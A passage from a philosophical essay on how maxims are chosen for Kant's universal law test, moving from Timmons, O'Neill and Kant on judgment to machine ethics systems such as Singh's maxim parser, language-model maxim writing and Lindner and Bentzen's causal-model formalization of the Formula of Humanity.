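Timmons calls himself a "happy-go-lucky optimist" about the problem and thinks critics have overlooked an obvious solution. He first distinguishes a *criterion of rightness*, which specifies what makes an act right, from a *decision procedure*, which people use to find out whether an act is right.

The criterion that makes an act right can differ from the procedure people should use to decide what to do. Litmus paper turns red in acid, but turning litmus paper red is not what makes a liquid an acid. In Timmons's moral example, happiness makes acts right, but people produce more of it by looking after their own well-being than by trying to calculate everyone's. The criterion would then be utilitarian and the procedure egoistic.

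Timmons thinks that the Formula of Universal Law is mainly a decision procedure and the Formula of Humanity mainly a criterion of right and wrong. On his view, a false promise is wrong because of how it treats the lender as a rational agent, and its maxim's failure of the universal law test is only a reliable sign of that wrongness. So we should decide which details belong in a maxim by asking which ones bear on humanity as an end in itself.

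He finds a partial list of these details in the duties Kant sets out in the *Metaphysics of Morals*. Words such as "lying," "servility," "malice" and "ingratitude" name features that are always relevant. Other details matter only in some cases. A person's age, for example, is relevant to how thrifty they should be, but often not to anything else they do. An agent should then test a maxim that contains *all and only* the relevant features.

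This gives a clear answer in John's case. His maxim must include that his promise is false, but not his name or birthplace, which have no bearing on how he treats the lender. In the case of the murderer at the door, both the lie and the life it would save are relevant. Timmons thinks a maxim that includes both can presumably become a universal law.

Timmons accepts that such maxims already contain moral judgments but denies that this makes the argument circular. He sees no reason why the universal law test has to start from morally neutral descriptions. *Maxims and thick ethical concepts* (2006) also connects maxims with moral vocabulary, using Bernard Williams's idea that some concepts, such as cruelty, both describe and evaluate. Timmons's reply is reasonable as a defence of Kant, but it means giving up on deriving moral conclusions from non-moral facts alone.

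He also considers whether the Formula of Humanity makes the universal law test unnecessary. He concedes that we can often reach a verdict without the test, but thinks it helps people take an impartial view when they are tempted to make exceptions for themselves.

Unlike O'Neill, Timmons can include the fumes in the maxim we test for Tom, which becomes something like "When the power is out, I will run a generator whose fumes may kill my neighbours, in order to keep my food cold." But the right description does not guarantee the right verdict. Although the maxim now includes the fact that matters most, there is still no practical contradiction. We could find a contradiction in the will, since no rational person wants their neighbours to do this, but that would normally mark a wide duty, and a duty not to expose neighbours to deadly fumes should be strict.

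The corrected maxim is also no longer Tom's, because he never thought about the fumes. O'Neill tests the principle the agent really holds, and Timmons tests the one the facts call for. O'Neill's test is better suited to judging Tom's character, and Timmons's to deciding whether he should turn off the generator.

Timmons doesn't provide a routine for listing the relevant features, and he acknowledges that a complicated case may require testing a series of maxims. Someone has to recognise that an act is servile or malicious before they can use those words to choose a maxim.

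### Kant's regress argument

Kant explains why rules cannot do all of this recognizing in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (A132–134/B171–174, where A and B refer to the first and second editions). He defines the power of judgment as the ability to determine whether something falls under a given rule. His argument can be set out as follows:

1. A rule is general, so it can apply to many cases.
2. To apply it, a person has to recognize that the case in front of them is one of those cases.
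3. Suppose that this always required another rule.
4. That rule would also be general, so applying it would require a third rule, and so on without end.
5. Anyone who manages to apply a rule must therefore recognize some case without consulting a further rule.

Dunn (2026), in *On Act-Types and Act-Tokens*, illustrates the point with a doctor who knows what typhoid is but cannot tell that a patient has it. A longer textbook might help, but at some point the doctor has to look at a rash and see that it matches the description. Kant calls judgment "a special talent that cannot be taught but only practiced."

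The argument rules out a complete rule for application, one that would settle every question about how to apply rules, including how to apply itself. "Put only morally relevant details in your maxim" is not complete in this sense, because people must still recognize which details are relevant. Adding a definition of relevance would help only if they could recognize what satisfies the definition.

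But the argument allows a maxim that someone has already written to be checked mechanically. A theorem prover compares strings of symbols with fixed patterns. Its designers built it to make these comparisons, so it doesn't need another rule to tell whether two symbols match. The argument also allows for rules that help people without settling everything, such as a list of symptoms. And it doesn't show that only humans can recognize cases, since it requires only that recognition not always depend on a further rule.

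Kant's problem also differs somewhat from Anscombe's, because Kant starts with a rule and asks whether a case falls under it, while Anscombe's problem is which description of the act to use. John's act clearly falls under all four of his descriptions, so Kant's question doesn't help us choose among them. O'Neill makes a similar point when she says that judging whether a case falls under a rule is "blind to the problem" because it takes the rule as given.

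### Judgment without a rule to start from

In the *Critique of Judgment*, Kant distinguishes *determining* judgment, which applies a given rule, from *reflecting* judgment, which starts with a particular case and looks for a concept or rule to fit it. In O'Neill's example, checking whether a bird is a chaffinch takes determining judgment, while trying to work out what sort of bird it is takes reflecting judgment. Scharding's *Crafting Maxims* (2016) uses both kinds to explain how people formulate and test maxims, which she writes in the form "In condition C, I do action A."

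Vaccarino Bremner argues that people form and revise their maxims through reflecting judgment, while the moral law determines whether the resulting maxims are permissible. She discusses cases from the philosopher Jonathan Dancy. Causing someone pain is wrong. It may not be wrong if the pain is a legal punishment for a crime, but it is wrong again if the court convicted the person unjustly. A prison officer who learns these facts one at a time would have to revise his maxim twice. On Vaccarino Bremner's account, he can change his principle in response to the new facts instead of simply applying the old one to them.

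In her later work, O'Neill rejects this use of reflecting judgment. She argues that reflecting judgment needs a particular case to work on, but when people are deciding what to do, the act does not exist yet. She accepts that noticing bullying is important, but considers it theoretical judgment. A person who has noticed it still has to decide whether to intervene.

Vaccarino Bremner replies that calling something "bullying" instead of "teasing" already suggests how to respond. This seems right, since a teacher who sees two children laughing at a third has done most of the moral thinking by the time she chooses between those words. But we would also like to know when a revision improves a maxim. The prison officer revises his maxim because of an unjust conviction, and John revises his because of a lighthouse. An account of how people form maxims from particular facts doesn't by itself show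 that only the officer's fact is relevant.

Dunn thinks judgment is needed again after the test. The test concerns types of act, such as helping a friend, but a person has to perform a particular act, such as carrying the friend's sofa downstairs on Saturday. Dunn holds that choosing the particular act most deserves to be called practical judgment. If this is right, even a perfect method for writing maxims would leave the agent to decide which particular act to perform.

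### Algorithm, guidance or neither

None of these positions provides an algorithm for getting from a situation to the right maxim. The table shows what each one offers instead.

| Position | Source of the maxim | Help with finding it |
|---|---|---|
| O'Neill in 1975 | The principle the agent really acts on | Guidance: check for bias, ignorance and self-deception. Denies that agents have to choose among descriptions. |
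| Maxims as policies of life | The agent's general way of living | Guidance: ignore details of a single occasion. |
| Rawls | A sincere and rational agent | None. Sets out steps for testing a maxim once the agent has one. |
| Herman | Moral upbringing | Guidance: pay attention to what one has learned to see as morally dangerous. |
| Timmons | Features that bear on humanity as an end | Guidance: use the duties Kant lists. |
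| Vaccarino Bremner | Reflecting judgment | Guidance: revise maxims in response to new facts. |
| Schumski | A sensibility that the formula itself describes | Denies that a separate method is needed. |

Rawls's steps look the most like an algorithm, but they take the maxim as given. Dunn says that O'Neill and Herman explicitly deny that the categorical imperative is an algorithmic decision procedure.

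A Kantian could also say that Kant never promised a method. Freyenhagen (2011), in *Empty, Useless, and Dangerous*, discusses the reply that the *Groundwork* aims only to clarify and justify the highest principle of morality. On this reading, its examples illustrate duties that readers already accept. Freyenhagen objects that this reply leaves open whether Kant's theory can give specific guidance anywhere else.

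He also describes a more modest view of the test, on which people already know their duties and use it to stop themselves from explaining those duties away. This would make an algorithm unnecessary, and the test might well stop someone who openly considers making an exception for himself. But people can also explain a duty away while writing the maxim. Helen describes her nephew as the candidate who will get on with the team, without ever proposing to make an exception for him, and her maxim passes the test.

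## Who supplies the maxim when a machine acts

A manager who hires her relatives can't easily find out whether she does it for the good of the team or because they are relatives. Engineers can read a machine's code and run it again with one input changed, which seems to make the machine an easier case, but they still have to decide what counts as its maxim. O'Neill told people to test the principle they really act on, and it isn't obvious that a machine has such a principle, or whose principle it would be.

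### A parser for a military drone

Singh built a theorem prover that tests maxims. To make it usable in practice, she imagines an "ethics engine" in which an input parser turns a moral dilemma into a maxim for the prover to test, and an output parser turns the verdict into an instruction.

Her example for the input parser is an AI-operated drone that might bomb a weapons factory, although shrapnel would probably hurt civilians in the hospital next door. In the maxim she gives, the circumstance is being at war, the act is bombing a factory next to a hospital, and the goal is to end the war soon.

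Someone had to choose to mention the hospital in this maxim. "I will bomb a weapons factory to end the war soon" describes the same strike just as accurately. The word "I" is also a problem, because a country is at war, not the drone. The country's government wants the war to end, but the officer who launches the drone may only want to carry out an order, and the drone's software may contain only a set of coordinates to reach. The parser would have to choose among these goals.

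Even the right choice might not help much. If every army bombed factories next to hospitals, injuries to patients would not stop the bombing from shortening wars. As with the fumes from Tom's generator, the most important fact does not affect whether the act achieves its goal.

Singh suggests that future work could define heuristics for "moral closeness" or use machine learning to learn maxims. The heuristics would need a definition of moral relevance, which her system lacks. Learning maxims would reintroduce a fault she finds in Delphi, a system trained on human moral judgments. An early version gave the answer that its user should commit genocide if this made everyone happy, and Singh objects that nobody can determine why. With a learned parser, the theorem prover could list every fact behind its verdict on the strike, but it might be impossible to explain why the parser had left out the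 hospital.

A parser would also be a good target for anyone who wanted a particular verdict. *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* warns that the danger of deceit is greatest when a human operator orders a robot to do something unethical, and that machine ethics had not yet tackled the problem of ensuring correct input. The operator might get the desired verdict without lying, by giving an accurate report that mentions the factory and leaves out the hospital.

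### Murder as the destruction of cells

Olson's logic, which assumes properly specified maxims, may permit Karli to murder Jan if someone describes the murder as destroying a collection of cells. Olson cites the tragedy of Oedipus, who killed a stranger on the road without knowing that the man was his father, to show that such descriptions matter. We can see why the murder might pass by running the description through his universalizing rule. Suppose that Karli's goal is again to hold a job securely:

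For(Does(karli, destroy(cells)), SecurelyPoss(karli, j))

The cells appear only in the behaviour, so the rule puts "there is some" in front of them:

∀a₁, j₁ [ Wills(a₁, SecurelyPoss(a₁, j₁)) → ∃c₁ Does(a₁, destroy(c₁)) ]

Under this law, everyone who wants a secure job destroys some collection of cells. People could comply by scratching their arms, so nobody has to die. Nothing therefore threatens Karli's hold on the job, and her maxim passes the test.

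Olson calls the description true but not properly specific. Adding detail doesn't necessarily fix this. "Karli destroys a collection of thirty trillion cells" is more specific but obscures the murder just as much. The description needs to include the fact that the cells are a person, and Olson accepts that picking out such facts probably still takes moral intuition.

Nobody in conversation would describe a murder purely as a series of physical movements, but a robot's software may well describe its actions that way. It might record only that a gripper closed at a certain position with a certain force. If a program took its maxims from that record, only the numbers would distinguish holding someone's hand from crushing it.

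### The goal a programmer writes down

One way to avoid stating the maxim as motor commands is to take it from the machine's builders. Manna and Nath (2021), in *Kantian Moral Agency and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that today's machines follow imperatives that programmers encode as commands. In their view, programmers choose these commands to give users happiness or pleasure, so the machine's purpose is someone else's.

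Suppose Priya uses an AI assistant to book a restaurant for dinner on Friday. The programmer wrote the assistant to get users a table they like, and the company sells it to earn subscriptions. The universal law test might give different results for a maxim of booking a table in order to eat and a maxim of booking a table in order to keep a subscriber.

The programmer's stated goal may also be wrong. The programmer might write in a comment that the assistant treats restaurants fairly, while the code holds tables that nobody will use. The comment has the same standing as Helen's belief that she cares about the team. It is evidence of what the programmer intended, and we would have to look at the assistant's behaviour to find out whether the code fits that intention.

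### Reading a maxim off a plan

Some programs represent their goals explicitly. A planner, for example, takes a description of the current situation, a goal and a list of possible actions, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Both parts of a maxim, the act and the purpose, seem to be readable from such a program.

Gips (1991), in *Towards the Ethical Robot*, lists what a robot would need in order to judge its actions by their consequences:

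1. a way to describe the situation
2. a way to generate possible actions
3. a way to predict what each action would lead to
4. a way to evaluate the result

He regards only the fourth as the "ethical" component, even when the prediction is hard. This division would not work for a robot that applied the universal law test, because the description of the situation and the list of actions determine which maxims the robot can test. They can therefore determine the verdict before any ethical component runs.

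Gips thought the categorical imperative "might be tough to implement" and saw more promise in ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as not killing, not deceiving and keeping promises. He also asked whether all ten could be derived from the categorical imperative, but did not try to answer.

Suppose that Priya's assistant contains a planner. Priya likes three restaurants and will not know which one she feels like until Friday evening. The planner has three actions:

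- **reserve(r)** is possible if restaurant r has a free table. Priya then holds a table there.
- **ask** gets Priya's choice on Friday at 6 pm.
- **cancel(r)** is possible if Priya holds a table at r. She then no longer holds it.

The goal is that at 8 pm Priya holds a table at the restaurant she has chosen and nowhere else. The planner finds this plan:

1. reserve(Luigi's)
2. reserve(Saffron)
3. reserve(Blue Door)
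4. ask
5. cancel the two that Priya did not choose

We now know the goal and every step. Here are some maxims that fit them:

| Maxim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| I will reserve a table at a restaurant, so that my user can eat there. | Passes | Reservations still work if everyone who wants a table reserves one. |
| When my user is undecided, I will reserve three tables and later cancel two, to keep her choice open. | Fails | Restaurants would expect most bookings to fall through and accept more than they could seat, so a booking would no longer guarantee a table. |
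| When my user is undecided between Luigi's, Saffron and Blue Door, I will reserve a table at each and later cancel two, to keep her choice open. | Passes, if few people are undecided between these three | Restaurants would hardly notice the extra cancellations. |
| When my user is undecided, I will take several options and give back the ones she does not need, to keep her choice open. | Unclear | This works for ordering shoes in two sizes from a shop with plenty of stock, but not for tables on a Friday night. |

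The second maxim seems to be the right one to test, because it shows how the plan affects restaurants and other diners. But the code does not single it out. The planner works with individual actions, each of which is innocent on its own. If we add Hooker and Kim's requirement to state the agent's reasons in the most general form, we have to decide whether the real reason was about restaurants or about keeping options open in general.

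Hooker and Kim argue that because actions rest on reasons, they have a conditional form that suits machine instructions. Many instructions have the form "if C, then A," but C is not always a reason. The assistant can reserve a table at Luigi's only if one is free. That condition makes the booking possible but does not explain why the assistant makes three bookings. An engineer extracting Hooker and Kim's action plans from code would have to separate the conditions that justify an action from those that merely allow it.

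Engineers can run the planner's case again with different details, which nobody can do with Helen. If they add three more restaurants and it books all six, the number three was not part of its policy. If it also holds several appointments at a busy clinic, restaurants were not part of the policy either. Rerunning the case is a much better version of the day-care question that Hooker and Kim put to their ambulance driver.

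It is hard to know where to stop, though. The planner would probably produce the same kind of plan for anything that fitted its list of actions, because it only searches for a sequence that reaches the goal. If its maxim is the principle behind everything it does, the maxim is something like "I will take whatever available steps achieve the goal I have been given." This describes the software accurately, but it is the same for every plan, good or bad. Parfit's egoist has the same problem, because his policy covers both theft and putting on a coat. Priya could not use a verdict on such a maxim to decide whether her assistant may book three tables.

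The engineer who wrote the planner's list of actions also left out, perhaps without noticing, the couple who could not get a table because Priya was holding three. Unlike Tom, who could have thought about his neighbours, the planner has no way to represent the couple.

### Maxims written by a language model

A language model can start from an ordinary description of a situation, so it might do the job of Singh's parser. Sanwoolu (2025), in *Kantian Deontology for AI*, defends this idea and tries it out informally on Google's Gemini. The prompt told Gemini that Harry had baked bread in an inefficient oven, and asked it to reason as a Kantian, state Harry's maxim and determine whether it could be universalized. A second prompt asked for other possible maxims. Gemini produced four in all, which the table puts in shorter form:

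| Maxim | Gemini's verdict |
|---|---|
| I will bake in an inefficient oven, although it wastes energy and resources. | Cannot be universalized |
| I will use the appliances I have, however inefficient, to achieve my goals. | Likely fails |
| I will use this oven because I cannot afford a better one. | May pass or fail, depending on framing and context |
| I will use this oven just this once, and work towards something more sustainable. | More likely to pass |

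Sanwoolu takes the third maxim as a sign that the model can simulate sensitivity to morally relevant facts, in this case economic disparity. But the prompt did not mention Harry's income or his plans, and the model added them when Sanwoolu asked for alternatives. The four maxims fit four different people who might have used the oven, and the prompt does not show which of them Harry is.

The fourth maxim also shows how easily a model could help with tailoring. John Doe could write that he will make a false promise just this once and work towards being honest. If everyone in need allowed themselves one false promise, lenders could not trust anyone borrowing for the first time, so his maxim should still fail the test. A model that counted good intentions in the maxim's favour might pass it.

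Gemini's reasons are doubtful as well. It rejected the first maxim because inefficient appliances would use up resources and harm the environment. On Korsgaard's practical reading, the question is whether Harry would still get his bread, and he probably would. Sanwoolu similarly criticizes the verdict on the second maxim because it rests on consequences rather than on a contradiction in what Harry wills. A Kantian would say that Harry cannot will a law that depletes resources he will sometimes need.

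This was one conversation with a 2024 model, so it doesn't show how often language models reason like this, and newer ones may do better. A model that reasoned better would still have no information about why Harry used the oven, though it might ask.

Sanwoolu argues on theoretical grounds that transformers, the type of neural network behind Gemini, have a functional equivalent of practical judgment. A transformer uses self-attention to weigh each word in light of the others, so it can treat "lies" differently in "Speak no lies" and "He lies down." Sanwoolu compares this to Kant's account of judgment, in which a person places a particular case under a general concept.

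The comparison works best when the difficulty is understanding what a sentence means. In Harry's case, "Harry used the oven he had" and "Harry wasted energy" are both clear, and a system could understand both without knowing which belongs in his maxim.

Sanwoolu's other example, in which an agent promised Toby $5,000 under duress, comes closer to the problem. Following Vaccarino Bremner, Sanwoolu has the agent revise a maxim of always keeping promises to allow breaking those made under duress, and the new maxim passes the test. A language model could surely write the same revision, since people have discussed coerced promises at length. It might also avoid making an exception for promises made on a Tuesday, because its training data contains so many human judgments about promises. It would then depend on those judgments for the description, much as Herman's agent depends on her upbringing.

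### Whether a model acts on the principle it states

If a model writes a good maxim for its own action, we would also want to know whether the maxim influenced that action. One measure in *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?* (Fukui, 2026) draws on the idea of universalizability, though the paper does not test maxims.

Fukui ran more than 600 simulations with four models: Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o mini, Qwen3-Next and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In each simulation, ten agents running on the same model talked for 16 turns while a scripted facilitator put them under growing social pressure, including shaming and threats of exclusion. The agents received either no ethical instructions, a short list of rules, the same rules with reasons, or a description of themselves in terms of virtue. Each agent produced public speech, a private monologue and whispers to other agents.

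Fukui's measure, inspired by universalizability, scores from 0 to 1 how consistent an agent's value judgments are across the dilemmas in a simulation. Llama scored high, but Fukui attributes this to formulaic repetition. Sonnet's consistency came with signs of deliberation and attention to the other agents as individuals. An agent can therefore be consistent without having thought about a principle. For example, a program that gave every question the same refusal would be more consistent than most people. The measure also doesn't involve universalizing a maxim, because it only compares one agent's judgments across several situations.

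Fukui also measured how far the agents' output repeated the wording of their ethical instructions, and compared this with their scores for deliberation, consistency and recognition of others. The correlations ranged from −0.161 to 0.256, and none was statistically significant. With only 24 experimental conditions to compare, he could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Still, the results do not support the assumption that a model which repeats a maxim from its instructions is reasoning with it.

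An agent's private monologues may not reveal its real maxim, since they are also text that the model produced. They may also suggest a different maxim from the agent's public text, and we would then have to choose between the two. In an earlier study with Llama in Japanese, Fukui found that a short list of rules widened the gap between what agents wrote privately and how they behaved in public, and that adding reasons narrowed it. The new analysis confirmed this pattern for Llama but did not find it in the other three models. Fukui's measures count keywords in the agents' text, and he presents them as exploratory, so they cannot establish what caused an agent to act.

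### Constraint without moral agency

It may be a mistake to look for a machine's own maxim. Manna and Nath argue that a genuine Kantian machine is not feasible because Kantian agency requires free will and the ability to choose otherwise. They compare machines with Kant's shopkeeper, who conforms to duty by charging everyone the same price, but does so because it is good for business. They think a machine can at most conform to duty, not act *from* duty, and they propose a "utility-based Kantian ethical performer" instead.

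Sanwoolu agrees that AI systems lack the freedom and autonomy of a Kantian agent, but argues that Kant's formula can still be used to guide them. A child can obey a parent's rule against lying without understanding the reasons for it. The child's honesty is still good, although we would not call the child a full moral agent. Similarly, engineers could make a machine's behaviour conform to the universal law test without holding the machine responsible for it. Sanwoolu is replying to Talbot, Jenkins and Purves, who argued in 2017 that deontological standards do not apply to robots because such standards require moral agency.

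This seems right about behaviour. Software that refuses to make a false promise protects a lender equally well whether or not it has free will. But the universal law test judges maxims, which makes the lack of agency a problem. When John Doe adds his name to his maxim, we can object that this is not the principle he acts on. If a machine has no principle of its own, we cannot make the same objection to whatever maxim an engineer writes for it. We then could not use O'Neill's answer to Anscombe, and the engineer would have to choose among the true descriptions.

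In the example of the child, too, the parent has already decided that the rule should mention lying and that it covers lies to strangers as well as relatives, so the child only has to follow it.

Singh mentions the more radical view that human ethics cannot apply to AI at all and that philosophers must develop new theories for it. She cites a 2021 article by Tafani on the categorical imperative as an algorithm. A new theory might avoid Kant's demands about freedom, but if it judged machines' actions under particular descriptions, someone would still have to choose those descriptions.

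### Learning maxims by watching people

Sanwoolu proposes that machines learn to form maxims by observing people who already reason as Kantians. The method is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a person's goals from their behaviour. The system would sort the actions it observed under maxims and then check whether each maxim could hold universally. For example, it might observe a doctor treating diabetic patients and infer a maxim of recommending drugs that treat a condition without harming the patient.

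That maxim already excludes harm, so the universal law test adds little. Knowing which drugs would harm this patient is still very important, but that is a medical question that Kant's test does not answer.

Kant's shopkeeper example shows why it is hard to infer maxims from behaviour. An honest shopkeeper and one who cares only about his reputation would both charge a child the same price as anyone else. A program trained only on their prices could not distinguish the two maxims, and it might learn to be fair only when unfairness would be bad for business.

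Better data would help. The two shopkeepers would probably behave differently towards a confused tourist who was leaving town that night and had no way to complain. An engineer could include such cases in the training data, but would first have to realize that a customer's ability to complain might influence one shopkeeper and should influence neither.

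## Whether the Formula of Humanity avoids the problem

John Doe can make a false promise pass the universal law test by including his birthplace in the maxim. But his birthplace makes no difference to the lender, who hears the same lie and loses the same money. This makes Kant's second wording, the Formula of Humanity, look more promising, since it concerns how John treats the lender. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers who find Kant's views attractive do so because of this formula.

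The Formula of Humanity also seems easier to program, because nobody has to work out what it would mean for everyone to do the same thing. Kroy's partial formalization covered this formula too, but Lindner and Bentzen went much further in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, defining a complete rule and implementing it in software.

### A causal model of means and ends

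Lindner and Bentzen describe each situation with a causal model that has eight parts. The table shows each part for their example of someone who presses a light switch to read a book.

| Part | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Actions open to the agent, who does exactly one | *press* |
| B | Background conditions | *bulbBroken* |
| C | Consequences | *lightOn*, *canReadBook* |
| F | Structural equations, which state when each consequence is true | *lightOn* := *press* ∧ ¬*bulbBroken*; *canReadBook* := *lightOn* |
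| G | The goals of each action | *canReadBook* |
| P | Patients: the people whose treatment matters, including the agent | the reader |
| K | The "affects" relation: which actions and consequences affect which patients, positively (+) or negatively (−) | (*canReadBook*, reader, +) |
| W | Situations, which fix the chosen action and the background conditions | *press* is true, *bulbBroken* is false |

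One fact is a *but-for cause* of another if both are true and the second would be false without the first. To check this, the program sets the first fact to false and recalculates the rest from the equations. If the reader had not pressed the switch, the room would have stayed dark, so *press* is a but-for cause of *canReadBook*, written *press* ⇝ *canReadBook*.

To state the rule, let a be the action, let p be a patient, and let v ▷ p mean that v affects p, positively or negatively.

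- **End(p):** At least one goal of a affects p positively, and no goal of a affects p negatively.
- **Means₁(p), or Reading 1:** The action causes something that affects p and that in turn causes a goal. In symbols, ∃v [ a ⇝ v ∧ v ▷ p ∧ ∃g ( v ⇝ g ∧ Goal(g) ) ].
- **Means₂(p), or Reading 2:** The action causes something that affects p, whether or not this contributes to a goal. In symbols, ∃v [ a ⇝ v ∧ v ▷ p ].

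Here v can be the action itself or one of its goals, since any true fact is trivially a but-for cause of itself. The rule then permits an action if everyone who counts as a means also counts as an end:

∀p [ Means(p) → End(p) ]

Lindner and Bentzen think Reading 1 is probably closer to what people ordinarily mean by using someone. Reading 2 is closer to what some people expect of a Kantian, which is to consider everyone their actions directly affect. They leave the choice to whoever builds the model.

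The background conditions, action and goals are roughly the three parts of a maxim, so this approach still needs most of what the universal law test needed. But it doesn't need the universalized world, so John's trick fails. He can list his birthplace among the background conditions, but his lie still affects the lender and none of his goals benefits her, so the rule forbids it. The rule also permits someone to play tennis on a Sunday morning because the courts are empty, since this affects nobody else.

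### Flowers and a false promise

In one of Lindner and Bentzen's examples, Bob gives Alice flowers in order to please Celia, who will be happy when she sees Alice's delight. The equations are

*aliceHappy* := *giveFlowers*

*celiaHappy* := *aliceHappy*

Bob's only goal is *celiaHappy*. Alice's happiness affects her and causes his goal, so she counts as a means. His goal doesn't affect her, so she doesn't count as an end, and the rule forbids the gift even though the gift leaves everyone better off. Utilitarianism would permit it. If we add *aliceHappy* to Bob's goals, Alice counts as an end and the rule also permits the gift.

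Bob buys the same flowers in both versions, and in both he wants Alice to be happy because his plan requires it. The verdict depends on whether her happiness is one of his goals or only a step towards one, and a programmer could reasonably write it either way.

Lindner and Bentzen accept that their rule is demanding. Under it, a taxi passenger must aim partly at the driver earning money, and someone who fights off a would-be murderer must aim partly at keeping the attacker out of jail. Most passengers just want to get to the station, and pay because they have to. That seems fine if the driver has agreed to the fare, but the model doesn't represent agreements.

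In the false-promise example, Bob borrows $100 from Alice with the goal of keeping it forever. Both the borrowing and the keeping benefit Bob and harm Alice. Alice counts as a means on either reading. She doesn't count as an end, because Bob's goal harms her and he has no goal that benefits her. The rule therefore forbids the loan.

The verdict is right, but nothing in the model represents a promise or a lie. The model would be the same if Alice had knowingly given Bob $100 that she could have used herself.

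We can also reverse the verdict without leaving out the harm to Alice. Suppose Bob wants the money to buy himself a phone and, because he likes Alice, to buy her a scarf:

- **Equations:** *phone* := *borrow*; *scarf* := *borrow*; *neverRepaid* := *borrow*
- **Affects:** (*phone*, Bob, +), (*scarf*, Alice, +), (*borrow*, Alice, −), (*neverRepaid*, Alice, −)
- **Goals:** *phone*, *scarf*

Alice is still a means, but one of Bob's two goals now benefits her and neither harms her. The rule therefore permits the false promise, however cheap the scarf is. Lindner and Bentzen's version forbids it because keeping the money forever is Bob's goal. But Bob could sincerely say that he doesn't mind Alice getting her money back, as long as he gets his phone. The scarf helps him the same way the lighthouse helped John.

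### Side effects

The two readings of "means" give different results in the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and the agent can pull a lever to send it onto another track, where it will kill one. The agent's goal is that the five survive.

To apply Reading 1, we suppose that the person on the side track somehow survives even though the agent pulls the lever. The five would still be safe, so the death doesn't contribute to the goal and the person isn't a means. Under Reading 2, the person is a means because the death is a direct consequence of pulling the lever, and no goal benefits them. An earlier version of *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* concludes that the agent may pull the lever under Reading 1 but not under Reading 2, and may refrain under both.

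The two readings also disagree about Tom's generator. Reading 1 permits him to run it in the basement, because his neighbours' deaths would not help to keep his food cold, and Reading 2 forbids it. Reading 2 therefore improves on the universal law test, under which it was hard to find any contradiction in his maxim even with the fumes included. However, Lindner and Bentzen intend their models to represent what the agent considers possible, and say that an agent uses only people she *knowingly* affects. Reading 2 would therefore forbid running the generator only for someone who knew about the fumes and didn't care. Tom never thought about them, so his neighbours would not appear in his model and he could run the generator under either reading.

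### Suicide and relief from pain

Bob is in so much pain that he wants to die. Lindner and Bentzen model his suicide like this:

- **Equation:** *dead* := *suicide*
- **Affects:** (*suicide*, Bob, +)
- **Goal:** *dead*

The act affects Bob and causes his goal, so he is a means. The goal doesn't affect him, so he isn't an end, and the rule forbids the act. Changing the plus sign to a minus makes no difference.

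In a comparison case, Bob has his leg amputated in order to survive. The amputation affects him negatively, but his goal of surviving affects him positively, so the rule permits it. The rule therefore doesn't forbid harming oneself as such.

But Bob wants to die because of the pain, and the man in Kant's own example also wants to escape his misery. We could just as well make relief the goal:

- **Equations:** *dead* := *suicide*; *painRelieved* := *dead*
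- **Affects:** (*suicide*, Bob, −), (*painRelieved*, Bob, +)
- **Goal:** *painRelieved*

Bob is still a means, but his goal now affects him positively, so the rule permits the suicide for the same reason it permits the amputation. Adding that death affects Bob negatively would not change this, because death is no longer a goal.

Lindner and Bentzen argue against modelling the case this way. They say the goal can't benefit Bob, who "cannot be affected positively by it" once he no longer exists. This is a serious argument, since we normally expect a person to be alive to feel relief. But people who call a death a mercy seem to disagree, and the rule can't settle the matter because it takes the "affects" relation as given.

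The argument also fits awkwardly with the trolley model, in which dying affects a person negatively. If death can be bad for people because they lose good years, it could presumably be good for them because it spares them terrible ones. Someone could defend treating the two cases differently, but they would have to do that before writing the model.

Kant thought that people who kill themselves treat themselves merely as a means, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* notes that it is hard to see how.

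Lindner and Bentzen implemented their rule in HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agent), a Python library that reads each model from a short file. Given the original suicide file, HERA classifies Bob as a means but not an end, and the act as impermissible. A user would only have to add the relief to the file and name it as the goal to get the opposite verdict.

### The drowning stranger and the neglected talent

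In another example, Alice is drowning after an accident, and Bob can either rescue her or refrain. The equation is

*drown* := *accident* ∧ ¬*rescue*

The goal of rescuing Alice is to keep her from drowning, and refraining has no goal. The rule permits both actions on both readings, because Bob doesn't use Alice by leaving her alone.

Melissa Fahmy's *Never Merely as a Means* (2023) separates two obligations in Kant's formula: a negative one never to use humanity merely as a means, and a positive one always to use it as an end. Lindner and Bentzen's rule covers the first. For the second, they add a *meritorious principle*, which requires choosing, from the permitted actions, one whose goals positively affect the most patients. Rescuing Alice benefits one person and refraining benefits nobody, so the principle requires Bob to rescue her.

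This works only because refraining has no goal. Lindner and Bentzen describe Bob as "going about his business," and people usually do that for some purpose. Suppose he wants to finish a picnic. Each action then has a goal that benefits one person, and Lindner and Bentzen let the agent choose freely, even at random, between tied actions. If Bob is sharing the picnic with a friend, refraining benefits two people, and the principle requires him to let Alice drown.

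They mention a possible second condition, to protect as many people as possible from harm caused by circumstances. That would favour the rescue but conflict with the first condition, and they don't say which should take priority.

The equation matters too. Bob must do exactly one of the two actions, so we could replace "not rescue" with "refrain":

*drown* := *accident* ∧ *refrain*

Under both equations, Alice drowns if Bob refrains and lives if he rescues her. They differ only in cases that can't happen, where Bob does both or neither. But to check whether refraining causes her death, the program sets *refrain* to false and leaves *rescue* false. Alice still drowns under the first equation, so refraining isn't a cause. Under the second she lives, so refraining is a cause, which makes her a means under Reading 2, and the rule forbids Bob to refrain.

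Lindner and Bentzen acknowledge another problem with but-for causes. If someone shoots a person who is already dying of poison, the shot isn't a but-for cause of the death. Suppose Bob shoots his poisoned uncle for the inheritance. If the model records only that death affects the uncle, he isn't a means on either reading, so both permit the shooting. If it also records that being shot affects him, Reading 2 forbids the shooting, but Reading 1 still permits it because Bob would have inherited anyway. Lindner and Bentzen leave aside more sophisticated definitions of causation because their own examples don't need them.

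Lindner and Bentzen say they cannot handle Kant's example of neglected talent. Bob could become a great artist, but he would rather be lazy and enjoy life. Both goals benefit only Bob, so the rule permits both and the meritorious principle gives a tie. Lindner and Bentzen could break the tie by adding people who would enjoy his paintings, but they decline because Kant considers developing one's talents a duty to oneself.

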